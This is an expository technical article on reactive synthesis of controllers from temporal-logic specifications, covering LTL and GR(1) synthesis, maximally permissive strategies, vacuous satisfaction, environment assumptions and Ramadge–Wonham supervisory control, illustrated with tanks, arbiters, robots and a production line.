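# Reactive synthesis of controllers from temporal-logic specifications, and the problem of overly restrictive safe strategies

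## How a controller is built from a specification, and three ways it can be too strict

Reactive synthesis is the automatic construction of a controller from a formal specification of what the controlled system must do. A designer writes the specification in a temporal logic, which has operators for time. An algorithm then either returns a controller that satisfies the specification however the environment behaves, or reports that no such controller exists. The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem in 1957, and engineers have since applied synthesis to circuits, device drivers, robots and manufacturing plants. A synthesised controller needs no debugging against its specification, but it often forbids harmless actions and sometimes satisfies the specification by doing nothing useful.

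### Reactive systems and the logic of their behaviour

*Synthesis of Reactive Systems* (Finkbeiner) defines reactive systems as computer systems that maintain a continuous interaction with their environment. A lift controller or a communication protocol keeps receiving inputs and producing outputs, whereas a payroll program reads its data, prints a result and stops. The controller is the part being designed, and the environment is everything the controller does not control, such as the person pressing the button, a leak in a pipe or the other circuits on a chip. Time advances in steps, and a run is the sequence of everything that happens. The theory allows infinite runs because, as *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) explains, nobody fixes in advance when such a system goes out of service, and a controller that works for exactly *n* steps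 is no use at step *n* + 1.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, describes runs of this kind. It adds a few operators to ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- X (next): "X closed" holds if the valve is closed one step from now.
- G (always): "G (level ≥ 1)" holds if the water never drops below level 1.
- F (eventually): "F full" holds if the tank is full now or at some later step.
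- U (until): "heater-off U full" holds if the heater stays off until the tank is full, and the tank does become full at some point.

The standard example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource, such as a communication bus, between two clients. Client 1 sends a request r1 and waits for a grant g1; client 2 does the same with r2 and g2. The formula G(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2) forbids two grants at once. The formula G(r1 → F g1) nests F inside G to require that a grant eventually follow every request from client 1, and a matching formula covers client 2.

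Mutual exclusion is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. The two response formulas are liveness properties, meaning that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this distinction precise in *Defining Liveness*. If a run violates a safety property, it has a finite prefix that no continuation can make satisfy the property. A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite prefix, because the good thing may still happen. They also proved that every property of runs is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "until" combines a safety property (the heater never goes on before the tank is full) with a liveness property (the tank eventually fills).

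A requirement with a deadline is a safety property. Katoen (2007) points out in *Safety and Liveness Properties* that "the program terminates within 31 steps" is a safety property, while "the program eventually terminates" is a liveness property. If a designer writes F but means a deadline, the specification allows any finite delay.

### The game between controller and environment

A specification can be satisfiable, meaning that some run satisfies it, without being realizable, meaning that a controller can guarantee such a run. Ehlers and colleagues illustrate this with a coffee machine. Whenever someone presses the button, the machine must grind for two steps, starting at once, and then brew for three steps with the grinder idle. The machine can do this after a single press. But if the user presses in both step 1 and step 2, the first press requires the grinder to be idle in step 3, while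 the second requires it to be grinding. The controller cannot prevent the second press because the button is an input.

Synthesis algorithms therefore treat the problem as a game between the controller and its environment, which the controller wins if the run satisfies the specification. Treating the environment as an opponent makes the guarantee cover every case the model admits, even though real environments are seldom hostile. A strategy specifies what the controller may do next after each history. It is winning if every run that follows it satisfies the specification, and the winning region is the set of states from which a winning strategy exists. A specification is realizable exactly when the starting state lies in that region.

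The controller and the environment can move in either order. An arbiter, for example, may read a step's requests before it sets its grants. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026), the controller first picks an action, and the environment then picks one of the states that action can lead to. This order suits physical systems, where an action's result is uncertain, and the calculations in the rest of this section use it.

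For safety properties the game has a simple solution. The designer, or a translation program, first arranges the states so that each one carries whatever memory the property needs. To enforce "once open, the valve stays open for three seconds", for instance, a state must record how long the valve has been open. After that, the property amounts to a list of safe states that the run must never leave. The algorithm then works by deletion:

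1. Put every safe state into a set W.
2. For each state in W, look for an action whose possible successors all lie in W. Delete the state if it has no such action.
3. Repeat step 2 with the smaller W until a full pass deletes nothing.

In symbols, let T(s, a) be the set of states that can follow when the controller takes action a in state s. Start with W₀ = the safe states, and compute

Wₖ₊₁ = { s ∈ Wₖ : T(s, a) ⊆ Wₖ for some action a }

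until Wₖ₊₁ = Wₖ. The result is what mathematicians call a greatest fixpoint, the largest set of safe states in which the controller can stay for ever. The method is old and still current: *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) applies the same iteration to controllers that see only part of the state, after first turning the problem into a game over the controller's memories.

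The final W is the winning region. From any state in W, some action keeps every successor in W, so the controller can stay in W forever. From a state deleted in the first pass, the environment can answer any action with an unsafe state. From a state deleted in a later pass, it can answer any action with a state that is unsafe or was deleted earlier. The environment can therefore force a violation within *k* steps from any state deleted in pass *k*.

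The same set also shows which actions are harmless. In each state of W, allow every action whose successors all lie in W, and forbid the rest. This rule is a strategy in a wider sense than usual, because it may leave several actions open. Cano and colleagues call a winning strategy of this kind maximally permissive if every run that any winning strategy allows is also a run that it allows. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, state the result as a theorem: in a safety game, it is enough to forbid the controller's moves out of the winning region, and every winning strategy obeys that prohibition. A controller with a long memory gains nothing over the rule, because a single forbidden action, after whatever history, gives the environment a way to win. The maximally permissive strategy of a safety game is therefore unique and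 needs no memory beyond the current state, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) puts the cost of computing it at the number of states times the number of actions. (For liveness properties a most permissive strategy may not exist at all.)

### A water tank

Suppose a controller must keep the water level in a tank between 1 and 5. At each step it sets the inlet valve to open or closed. With the valve open, the level rises by 1 or 2. With it closed, the level stays the same or falls by 1. The environment determines which change occurs, through how much water the users draw.

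| Level | Open leads to | Closed leads to | Harmless if 1–5 is safe | Harmless if 1–3 is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 | open | open |
| 2 | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | open, closed | closed |
| 3 | 4 or 5 | 2 or 3 | open, closed | closed |
| 4 | 5 or 6 | 3 or 4 | closed | (unsafe) |
| 5 | 6 or 7 | 4 or 5 | closed | (unsafe) |

With safe levels 1 to 5, every level has at least one action that cannot take the tank outside this range, so the first pass deletes nothing and the winning region is the whole range. "Open" is harmless at levels 1 to 3 and "closed" at levels 2 to 5, which makes seven harmless pairs of level and action out of ten. An ordinary synthesis tool returns one action per level, so it keeps only five of these seven. At levels 2 and 3 it has to drop one of two harmless actions, and the specification gives no reason to prefer either. If it chooses "closed" at both,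 the controller refills only when the tank is down to level 1. An operator who wanted to fill the tank at level 3 before a busy hour could not, although doing so is safe.

If the safe levels are narrowed to 1 to 3, opening at level 2 could raise the water to 4, so opening must be ruled out at both level 2 and level 3. Three of the six pairs remain. The winning region is again the whole safe range, but because each level now allows only one action, the maximally permissive strategy is the same as the ordinary one.

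If the allowed range is tightened again, to levels 1 and 2, the algorithm begins to remove levels. In the first pass it removes level 1, because opening may lead to level 3 and closing may drain the tank to 0. In the second pass it removes level 2, because closing there may lead to level 1, which is no longer safe. No levels remain, so the specification is unrealizable.

Most real problems lie between these cases: some states break no rule, but the controller cannot guarantee safety from them. The tank has such states if its valve sticks. Suppose the safe range is again 1 to 5, but a valve once opened stays open for two steps. Each state must now record whether the valve is stuck. At level 4 with the valve stuck open, the water is within bounds, but the next step may take it to 6. The first pass deletes that state, along with level 5 with the valve stuck. Opening the valve at level 2 or 3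 can lead to one of these deleted states, so the controller may open a free valve only at level 1. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before any monitor could detect that something is wrong. A correct prohibition can therefore look too cautious to someone who watches only a single step.

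### Three problems under one name

People who call a synthesised controller "too restrictive" may mean any of three faults. Each needs a different remedy, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

The mildest is needless prohibition, where the strategy forbids actions that another correct strategy would allow. In the example of the tank with levels 1 to 5, an ordinary tool discards two harmless pairs. This happens because the tool is asked for one strategy when many are available, not because of a fault in the specification or the model. Permissive strategies and strategy templates avoid the problem by providing a set of strategies, without weakening the guarantee. Someone or something must still choose among the permitted actions, such as an optimiser, a human operator or a learning system behind a shield (a synthesised component that intervenes only where the specification requires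 it).

A designer can often see which of a controller's choices were made by the synthesis tool and not required by the specification. Kress-Gazit and Torfah (2019), in *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems*, describe skeletons, diagrams of a controller in which each output is true, false or open, where "open" means that either value would satisfy the specification. In their arbiter example, the tool's controller serves client 1 first whenever both clients ask at once, and the skeleton marks that choice as open.

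Forced strictness is harder to cure. In the tank with levels 1 to 3 the controller has no choice at any level, and no cleverer strategy would give it one, since the maximally permissive strategy already contains everything that any correct strategy allows. Something in the statement of the problem has to change. There are three places to look, and small changes in each give the controller some freedom back:

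- The requirement. If level 4 turns out to be tolerable, five of eight pairs are harmless, and at level 2 the controller can choose.
- The model of the environment. If a regulator upstream ensures that an open valve never adds more than 1, four of six pairs are harmless, again with a choice at level 2.
- The available actions. If the valve can also stand half open, which leaves the level unchanged or raises it by 1, five of nine pairs are harmless, and the controller can choose at levels 1 and 2.

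Each of these has a drawback. The first gives up part of the requirement, the second depends on how well the regulator works, and the third requires buying a better valve. With the sticking valve, the reverse happened. The safe range stayed at 1 to 5, and a coarser action alone removed every choice.

Unrealizability is the extreme case of forced strictness, and the same kinds of repair apply. Ehlers and colleagues offer two for the coffee machine. The first inserts F, so that grinding and brewing need only follow a press eventually. The controller may then finish one cup before it starts the next, and a single cup may count as the response to several presses. The second also contains F but adds an assumption, which is a condition on the environment under which the guarantee holds. Here the assumption is that nobody presses the button while the machine is running. They consider it reasonable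 if the machine does block or ignore such presses.

In larger specifications, the hard part may be finding the conflict. Kress-Gazit and Torfah add to the arbiter a signal that opens or closes access to the resource, and a rule that forbids grants while access is closed. The environment can keep access closed forever, and then the controller can't grant any request without breaking the rule. The specification therefore has two minimal unrealizable cores, which are sets of requirements that no controller can meet together, but that one could meet if any single requirement were dropped. Each core consists of the rule and one client's response requirement, and a designer has to resolve both.

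The remaining fault is empty satisfaction. If a designer specifies the arbiter by mutual exclusion alone, an arbiter that never grants anything satisfies G(¬g1 ∨ ¬g2). Doing nothing easily fulfils a safety property (Katoen's slides). To a client this looks like the worst over-restriction, but the specification is too weak, and relaxing it would only admit more idle controllers. A maximally permissive strategy does not help either, because it forbids only the double grant. It permits both useful service and permanent refusal, and leaves the choice to whoever picks the actions.

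Adding the two response formulas rules out the arbiter that never grants, but not one that Finkbeiner describes, which ignores requests and grants the resource to client 1 and client 2 in turn forever. Every request is followed by a grant, but only because grants arrive regardless. *Synthesizing Non-Vacuous Systems* (2017) calls satisfaction vacuous, roughly, if the system also satisfies a stronger formula obtained by altering some part of the original. The alternating arbiter satisfies the response formula for client 1 vacuously, because it also satisfies the stronger formula "client 1 receives a grant again and again", which leaves out the request. The paper builds this test into synthesis, so that the tool looks for a controller that is not vacuous.

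Repairing such a specification by hand is easy to get wrong. To tie grants to requests, Kress-Gazit and Torfah suggest replacing the arrow in G(r1 → F g1) with an equivalence, G(r1 ↔ F g1). Read literally, the new formula forbids every later grant to client 1 after a step without a request, but the next request requires one, so no controller can satisfy the formula. The intended rule forbids only grants to a client that has made no new request since its last grant. A designer trying to fix empty satisfaction can thus end up with forced strictness in its extreme form. The tool reports that error, but it gives no warning when a specification is too weak, because synthesis succeeds. For this reason, Kress-Gazit and Torfah consider under-specification the harder of the two errors to detect.

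A controller can also satisfy a specification trivially by making the specification's assumption false. A specification with an assumption has the form "if the environment does this, the controller guarantees that", so it holds whenever the "if" part fails. Suppose someone adds to the tank's specification the assumption that the valve opens again and again. The controller can then keep the valve closed forever, and the tank may run dry without violating the specification. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) therefore requires that the environment be able to fulfil any assumption whatever the controller does. This rules out an assumption about the controller's own valve but can allow one about users' demand for water.

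## One correct controller per formula: from Church's problem to practical synthesis (from 1957)

The question behind the game of controller and environment is older than temporal logic. Alonzo Church posed it for circuits at a summer institute on symbolic logic in 1957, and again at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1962. He asked whether, given a logical requirement that relates an infinite stream of inputs to an infinite stream of outputs, there is a circuit that meets it, and whether that circuit can be computed from the requirement. Finkbeiner states the problem as finding a function f that assigns an output f(w) to every finite sequence w of inputs received so far. The function is correct if the requirement holds for every infinite input stream when f supplies the outputs.

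Because f receives only past inputs, no circuit can light a lamp exactly when someone will press a button at the next step. Pnueli (2006) says in *Synthesis of Designs* that this would require clairvoyance.

### Büchi, Landweber and Rabin

The early work used S1S, the monadic second-order logic of one successor, which refers to points in time directly. S1S expresses the arbiter's response requirement as "for every time x at which client 1 makes a request, there is a time y ≥ x at which client 1 receives a grant." The logician Richard Büchi had shown how to translate any S1S formula into an equivalent finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run step by step. The automaton accepts an infinite run if it can pass through designated states infinitely often.

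In 1969 Büchi and Lawrence Landweber used this translation to solve Church's problem. In each round of their game, the environment picks an input and the controller picks an output, while an automaton for the formula tracks the status of the requirement. They proved that an algorithm can determine which player wins, and that the winner needs only finite memory. A circuit can implement a finite-memory strategy, so whenever a correct function f exists, a correct circuit exists too, and the algorithm constructs it.

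The algorithm was too slow to be practical. Each negation in an S1S formula requires an automaton for the complement language, which can be exponentially larger, so nested negations can produce a tower of exponentials. No tower of fixed height bounds the running time for all formulas. Finkbeiner recounts that Larry Stockmeyer, in his 1974 thesis, called any attempt at an efficient algorithm "foredoomed".

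Michael Rabin's solution, published in 1972, instead treats the controller as an infinite tree that branches at every step according to the possible inputs, with the controller's output written at each node. Each branch is one possible run. Rabin built an automaton that reads whole trees and accepts exactly those in which every branch satisfies the formula. The specification is realizable if the automaton accepts at least one tree.

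Rabin's automaton accepts every correct controller, so it describes every choice the specification allows. But Church had asked only whether a correct controller exists, and the test for this produces only one tree, representing a single controller. In supervisory control, a tradition that began in the 1980s, the goal was instead to find the largest permitted set of behaviours.

### From an LTL formula to a machine

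Clarke and Emerson in 1981 and Manna and Wolper in 1984 had already derived programs from temporal logic by testing whether a formula was satisfiable. According to *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011), both approaches ignored the environment's role as an adversary. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner restored this role in 1989 by requiring the controller to satisfy an LTL formula against every environment. The formula G(r → F g), "every request eventually receives a grant", is small enough to follow through all five steps of their construction.

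1. Translate the formula into an automaton. Each state records which parts of the formula the rest of the run must still satisfy. The example needs two states, "nothing owed" and "grant owed". A request without a simultaneous grant leads from "nothing owed" to "grant owed", and a grant leads back. The automaton accepts a run that visits "nothing owed" infinitely often.
2. Make the automaton deterministic, so that each combination of input and output leads to exactly one next state. In general the automaton from step 1 may guess. For the formula F G quiet ("from some point on, the line stays quiet"), it guesses at some moment that the last disturbance has passed. With the whole run in hand one can check such a guess, but a controller in the middle of a run can't. The example is deterministic already.
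3. Turn the automaton into a parity game. Each state carries a number, and the controller wins if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. In the example "nothing owed" carries 0 and "grant owed" carries 1, so the controller loses if a grant stays owed forever.
4. Solve the game. In a parity game, the winner always has a strategy that depends only on the current position.
5. Read off the machine. The automaton's states become the machine's states, and the strategy supplies the output in each.

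Steps 1 and 2 can each produce an automaton exponentially larger than the input to that step. A formula of length n yields an automaton with up to 2^O(n) states. Shmuel Safra's 1988 construction turns an automaton with m states into a deterministic one with up to 2^O(m log m) states, so the result is doubly exponential in n. If the hidden constants are 1, a formula of length 10 gives up to 1,024 states after step 1 and up to 2^10,240 after step 2, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Solving the game takes time polynomial in the number of states and exponential only in the size of the winning condition, which is singly exponential in n, so the total remains doubly exponential. No algorithm can avoid doubly exponential time in the worst case, because LTL synthesis is complete for the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time.

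In this example, the controller is free to grant or not when no grant is owed, and when one is owed, it can still wait any finite number of steps. Finkbeiner's sample strategy for this game gives up this freedom by granting at every step, whether or not there has been a request. The strategy is correct, and the five steps include no criterion that would rank it below a strategy that grants only on request or one that leaves the choice open.

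### The GR(1) fragment

Bloem and colleagues write that the doubly exponential bound led people to regard synthesis as intractable and kept many practitioners from trying it. In 2006, Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar got around this bound by restricting the form of the specification. Their fragment of LTL, called GR(1) for generalised reactivity of rank 1, admits formulas of the form "if all the assumptions hold, then all the guarantees hold". Both assumptions and guarantees can include conditions on the initial state, safety rules about single steps, and recurrence conditions of the form GF p, meaning that p holds infinitely often.

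Bloem and colleagues use a lift as an example. They assume that no button is lit at the start, and that a lit button stays lit until the lift reaches its floor and then goes out. The controller must start the lift on the first floor, move it at most one floor per step, and never move it up unless some button is lit. For each floor, a recurrence guarantee requires that infinitely often either the floor's button is unlit or the lift is there. Since a lit button goes out only when the lift arrives, this means every request must be served.

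In such a specification the initial and safety parts define the board and the legal moves. What remains of the formula is the winning condition

(GF p₁ ∧ … ∧ GF pₘ) → (GF q₁ ∧ … ∧ GF qₙ).

Steps 1 and 2 of the general construction are unnecessary because the designer has already written everything in deterministic form. Solving the game takes O(mnN²) operations on sets of states, where N is the number of states. This is polynomial in N, but N doubles with every additional Boolean variable, so twenty variables give more than a million states.

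The algorithm has the controller pursue the guarantees in rotation. For each goal qⱼ, the algorithm builds layers of states around the states where qⱼ holds. From each layer the controller can either move towards a lower layer or stay where it is as long as some assumption pᵢ is false. It may stay there forever, because pᵢ then fails to recur and the implication is true. Once the run reaches qⱼ, the controller turns to the next goal. An outer loop in the algorithm discards states from which the rotation could not continue.

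Because GR(1) restricts the form of specifications, designers often need auxiliary variables, such as a flag that stays true while a request is outstanding, and they cannot express some requirements at all.

The main demonstration of GR(1) synthesis was on a real component, the arbiter of the AMBA AHB bus. AMBA is a standard by the chip designer ARM for connecting the parts of a chip, and up to 16 "masters", such as processor cores, may compete for this bus. The specification has four assumptions and eleven guarantees. In 2007 Bloem and others synthesised the arbiter for up to three masters, and by 2011 they had reached twelve. Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. Only a small fraction of that time was spent finding the winning region, and most of the rest was spent constructing the strategy. Finkbeiner reports that follow-up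 work reached all 16 masters.

The synthesised circuits were poor. For one master, the arbiter was about as large as a manual design. For ten, it was about a hundred times larger, while the manual design hardly grew. But the specification was short enough for outsiders to check, and ARM's helpdesk quickly found some errors in an early version.

Two of the eleven guarantees prevent the arbiter from satisfying the specification trivially. The first is a fairness rule, which requires that each master infinitely often either owns the bus or is not requesting it. The AMBA standard contains no such rule, but without it the arbiter could serve no master at all. The rule also excludes a design that the standard allows, in which the masters have a fixed order of priority. The second guarantee forbids grants without a request, except to a default master, which rules out the input-ignoring arbiter from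 the last section.

Bloem and colleagues also had to discard options that their algorithm had kept, because the computed strategy permitted several outputs in most situations and a circuit must produce one. A known method preserves all the permitted outputs by giving the circuit extra inputs that select among them, but in their experience this can make the logic far larger. To save chip area, they instead fixed the output signals one after another, choosing values that kept the circuit simple, which made the finished arbiter stricter than its specification.

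### Winning by making an assumption false

The GR(1) algorithm lets a controller win by making an assumption false, as the tank's controller could by keeping its valve closed. The same can happen when the assumption is about someone else. Suppose a robot in a storeroom must keep unloading crates that are too heavy for it alone. Its guarantee is GF unload, and a safety rule lets it unload only while a helper is in the room. The designer cannot program the helper, so the designer assumes GF helper, meaning that the helper is in the room again and again. The room has one doorway, which nobody can get through while the robot stands in it. At the start, the robot is in the doorway and the helper is outside.

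The designer expects the robot to step aside and to unload whenever the helper is there. But a robot that never moves also satisfies the specification, because the helper cannot come in and the assumption fails. No crate ever moves. The GR(1) algorithm does not distinguish between the two policies. One of its ways to win is to remain in place while an assumption is false, so its strategy allows the robot both to step aside and to stay. The robot's behavior then depends on how a later step fixes a single output, and a method that searches for small circuits may well select an output that never changes.

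Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues close one loophole of this type. In their example, the environment controls a signal x and the controller a signal y. The assumptions are that x stays on and that x and y are equal infinitely often. The guarantees are that y always equals x and that y is off infinitely often. While x stays on, no controller can meet both guarantees. Yet a controller can satisfy the implication by always setting y to the opposite of x. This breaks its own safety rule, but it also makes an assumption false, because x and y are never equal. Under a stricter reading, the controller must obey its safety rules for as long as the environment obeys its own. The specification is then unrealizable, so the designer learns that something is wrong. This reading does not rule out the robot that stands still in the doorway, because standing still breaks no safety rule.

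*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* would reject the designer's assumption because the robot can prevent the helper from fulfilling it. But the belief behind the assumption was reasonable, since the helper does keep coming if someone lets them in. Later work looked for ways to use that belief without encouraging controllers that obstruct the helper.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, leave the specification unchanged and add a condition on the strategy. They show the problem with two robots in a maze of six cells, whose upper and lower halves connect only through the two middle cells. The controller's robot must repeatedly visit the upper left and lower right corners, assuming the other robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right ones. Given this task, the GR(1) synthesis tool slugs produced a strategy in which the controller's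 robot waits until the other has gone up, then drives into the lower left corner and stays there forever. If the other robot hesitates at the start, the controller's robot parks in the middle passage instead. In both cases the other robot can no longer complete its rounds, so the assumption fails and the controller wins without completing its own rounds.

Their additional condition is called non-conflictingness. After every finite run that the strategy allows, the environment must still have some way to continue on which all its assumptions hold. In symbols, let L(f) be the set of infinite runs possible under strategy f, let A be the set of runs that satisfy the assumptions, and let pfx(·) give the finite beginnings of a set of runs. The condition is

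pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ A).

The robot in the doorway violates this condition at once, since no continuation lets the helper in. A designer cannot add the condition to the specification as another LTL formula, because LTL describes runs one at a time and the condition concerns what else could have happened at each point. Majumdar and colleagues instead added a fourth nested loop to the algorithm's usual three, and its worst-case complexity remains quadratic in the number of states. In the maze, the controlled robot now waits for the other to clear the passage, and both complete their rounds forever. However, the condition requires only one way to continue, so a controller may still force the other robot into a long detour.

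In *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer ask how cooperative a controller can be for a given specification. In their opening example, the environment includes a pilot. A flight stabiliser adds small forces to the pilot's own and guarantees little jitter if the pilot's inputs are well behaved. If the added forces can provoke the pilot into erratic inputs, the stabiliser can satisfy its specification that way.

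They grade controllers by what the controller can enforce alone and by what remains possible, at every point, with the environment's help. Seven such properties give 128 combinations, which logical equivalences reduce to 14 nontrivial levels. They illustrate some of the levels with a computer supplier. Whenever a customer's machine breaks, the supplier must eventually deliver a new one, or else get the old one working and bring free printing supplies. The contract assumes that every road blockade ends and that a technician who can work on the machine eventually fixes it. The supplier can also block the road.

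| Supplier's constant behaviour | Are the guarantees certain? | Can the assumptions still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the road and does nothing else | only if the assumptions hold | no |
| Blocks the road, brings printing supplies | only if the assumptions hold, but they always remain possible | no |
| Sends a technician with supplies, leaves the road open | only if the assumptions hold | yes |
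| Delivers new computers, blocks the road | yes | no |
| Delivers new computers, leaves the road open | yes | yes |

All five behaviours satisfy the implication used in ordinary synthesis, so an ordinary tool might return any of them. The hierarchy ranks the last highest and the first lowest, but it does not rank the technician against the supplier who delivers new computers behind a blockade. One is better for the environment and the other for the guarantees, so a designer has to say which matters more.

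The algorithm of Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer constructs a controller at the highest level it can enforce, and the controller moves to a higher level during operation if the environment's behaviour makes one possible. The algorithm works for all of LTL in doubly exponential time, the same complexity class as ordinary synthesis, though the automata are larger in practice. It also covers specifications that no controller can guarantee. An ordinary tool would return nothing for these, but this algorithm returns a controller that keeps open some run on which everything goes well. Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer left tests on industrial specifications to future work.

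### Assumptions that leave the environment its freedom

The designer can also repair the assumption itself. In the storeroom, the designer could assume that if the doorway is free again and again while the helper is outside, then the helper comes in again and again. A robot that blocks the doorway forever now makes the "if" part false and the assumption true, so it must still make its deliveries and has to step aside.

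Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute assumptions of this form automatically. They require three properties:

- Sufficient: under the assumption, the controller can win from every state from which controller and environment could win together.
- Implementable: the environment can always fulfil the assumption, as *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* already required.
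- Permissive: every run that satisfies the specification also satisfies the assumption. If Φ is the specification and Ψ the assumption, this means L(Φ) ⊆ L(Ψ), where L(·) is the set of runs that satisfy a formula.

The repaired assumption about the helper is sufficient, implementable and permissive. The original assumption, GF helper, is not implementable. A stronger version, "the helper comes in at once whenever the doorway is free", is sufficient and implementable but not permissive. It is again too restrictive, this time of the environment, because it excludes a helper who delays but still comes often enough for the unloading to continue.

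It matters most when the environment is another component with its own goals. Anand and colleagues describe a game in which the controller's goal is for the run to settle in the states v₁ and v₂, while the other component's goal is for it to settle in v₁ alone. The method of *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* would require the other component to leave v₁ again and again if the run keeps visiting it, so the controller could achieve its goal but the other component couldn't. The permissive assumption only limits the other component to finitely many uses of one harmful transition, so both can achieve their goals.

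Such assumptions are simple rules about the environment's moves. An unsafe move is one the environment must never make, and a co-live move is one it may make only finitely often. A live group is a set of moves of which the environment must make at least one infinitely often if the run keeps returning to the states where they are available. The helper's obligation to come through a free doorway is a live group with one member. Nayak (2026) describes how the algorithm finds these rules in *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*. It first computes the states from which the two players could win together, and marks as unsafe every environment move that leaves this region. It then finds the states that a run may visit only finitely often, and marks the moves into them as co-live. Finally, it works backwards from the states that the run must keep reaching,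 and forms live groups from the environment moves that lead towards them. Some of these groups apply only while the run keeps visiting a given set of states.

For a parity game with n positions, this takes O(n⁴) time. The 2008 method looks for an assumption with as few restrictions as possible, which is an NP-hard problem. Anand and colleagues gave up that minimality to gain permissiveness. Their prototype ran faster than existing tools on benchmarks from the annual synthesis competition. For an arbiter with two clients, it found less restrictive assumptions on the clients than those usual in the literature.

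Such an assumption describes what the controller needs from its environment, and someone must still make sure that the environment provides it. When the environment consists of other components, the assumption can serve as an extra requirement in their synthesis. Nayak develops this into a negotiation in which each component derives permissive assumptions about the others, and the components refine these until each has a contract it can satisfy. One application is a robot that works beside a person, adapting to whatever the person does and asking for help only when it could not otherwise make progress. Nayak tested this in simulation and on a real robotic arm. Strategy templates use the same kinds of rule to describe the controller's own options.

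### The tools

GR(1) became the standard choice for applications. In the robotics tool LTLMoP, for example, a user draws a map and states goals such as search and rescue, and the tool translates them into a GR(1) formula. Other researchers used synthesis to produce working device drivers, including one for an Intel Ethernet controller.

For full LTL, much of the progress came from avoiding the worst case. Bounded synthesis looks for a controller with at most k states and raises k until it finds one. This works because realizable specifications often have small controllers, even when the theoretical bound on their size is very large. A yearly competition has compared the tools since 2014, when it began with about 500 benchmark problems.

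One current tool for full LTL is Spot's *ltlsynt*, which translates the specification into a parity game much as in the five steps above. A companion program, *ltlfsynt*, handles formulas about finite runs, which suit tasks that end, and also supports inputs that the controller cannot observe. The *ltlsynt* documentation defines a controller as a function that assigns one output to each history of inputs, as in Church's problem. Such a controller does not show what else the specification would have allowed.

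## Supervisory control: forbidding as little as possible (from 1987)

In 1987 Peter Ramadge and W. Murray Wonham published a theory of supervisory control. Unlike Church's problem, it requires a correct controller to forbid as little as possible. The theory starts with a machine or factory that already runs by itself, which control engineers call the plant. The plant generates events, such as "the conveyor starts" or "a part arrives". A supervisor watches these events and decides after each one which events the plant may generate next.

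The supervisor can disable some events, called controllable, but not the others, called uncontrollable. It can keep a machine from starting a job, for example, but it cannot keep a running machine from finishing or breaking down. Formally, a supervisor is a function S that assigns to every finite history σ of events a set S(σ) of enabled events, and this set must always include all the uncontrollable ones. If S enables several events, the plant picks one of them in a way that the theory does not model. Ehlers and colleagues compare supervisors to parents, who can rule options out but cannot make things happen. (Later versions of the theory, which the next section covers, let a supervisor force events as well.)

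### Two machines and a buffer

A standard exercise is a production line with two machines. When machine 1 finishes a part, it puts the part into a buffer that holds only one. Machine 2 takes the part out when it starts. The supervisor can prevent a machine from starting, which is a controllable event, but not from finishing. Machine 1 must never add a part to a full buffer, and machine 2 must never start when the buffer is empty.

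Each machine is idle or working and the buffer is empty or full, which gives eight states. The table shows what the least restrictive supervisor does in each. A dash means the machine is already working and cannot start.

| Machine 1 | Buffer | Machine 2 | Start 1 | Start 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idle | empty | idle | enabled | disabled |
| idle | empty | working | enabled | – |
| idle | full | idle | disabled | enabled |
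| idle | full | working | disabled | – |
| working | empty | idle | – | disabled |
| working | empty | working | – | – |
| working | full | idle | (avoided) | (avoided) |
| working | full | working | (avoided) | (avoided) |

The requirement itself forbids starting machine 2 when the buffer is empty. Starting machine 1 when the buffer is full doesn't immediately violate the requirement, since machine 2 might take the waiting part before machine 1 finishes. But the supervisor can neither make machine 2 start nor stop machine 1 from finishing, so it has to avoid both states in which machine 1 is working and the buffer is full, and it does this by disabling "start 1" whenever the buffer is full. If machine 1 could hold a finished part until the supervisor released it, "finish 1" would be controllable, all eight states would be safe, and the supervisor would never need to disable "start 1".

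Stricter supervisors also keep the buffer safe. One disables both starts forever. Another lets machine 1 start only when machine 2 is idle and the buffer is empty. This supervisor differs from the table in only one entry, in the second row, but it prevents the two machines from ever working at the same time.

### Controllability and non-blockingness

If safety were the only requirement, the problem would be trivial. Ehlers and colleagues point out that one would only have to check the most restrictive supervisor, which disables everything it can, because if it permits an unsafe run, so does every other supervisor. But the most restrictive supervisor may also halt the plant halfway through a job.

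The theory therefore marks the plant states in which a task is complete. In the production line, the marked state is the one with both machines idle and the buffer empty. A supervisor is non-blocking if the plant can still reach a marked state, whatever has happened so far. Let L(S/G) be the set of finite histories that plant G can produce under supervisor S, and let Lₘ(S/G) be those that end in a marked state. Then S is non-blocking if every history in L(S/G) is the beginning of some history in Lₘ(S/G).

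The other central definition states which sets of histories a supervisor can enforce at all. Let K be a set of completed histories that the designer would like to permit, and let pfx(K) contain all their beginnings. K is controllable if

pfx(K)·E_uc ∩ L(G) ⊆ pfx(K),

where E_uc is the set of uncontrollable events and L(G) contains all histories of the plant without a supervisor. In words, if a history is permitted and the plant can continue it with an uncontrollable event, the longer history must be permitted too. In the production line, no controllable set can include a history in which machine 1 starts while the buffer is full, since "finish 1" could follow and overfill it.

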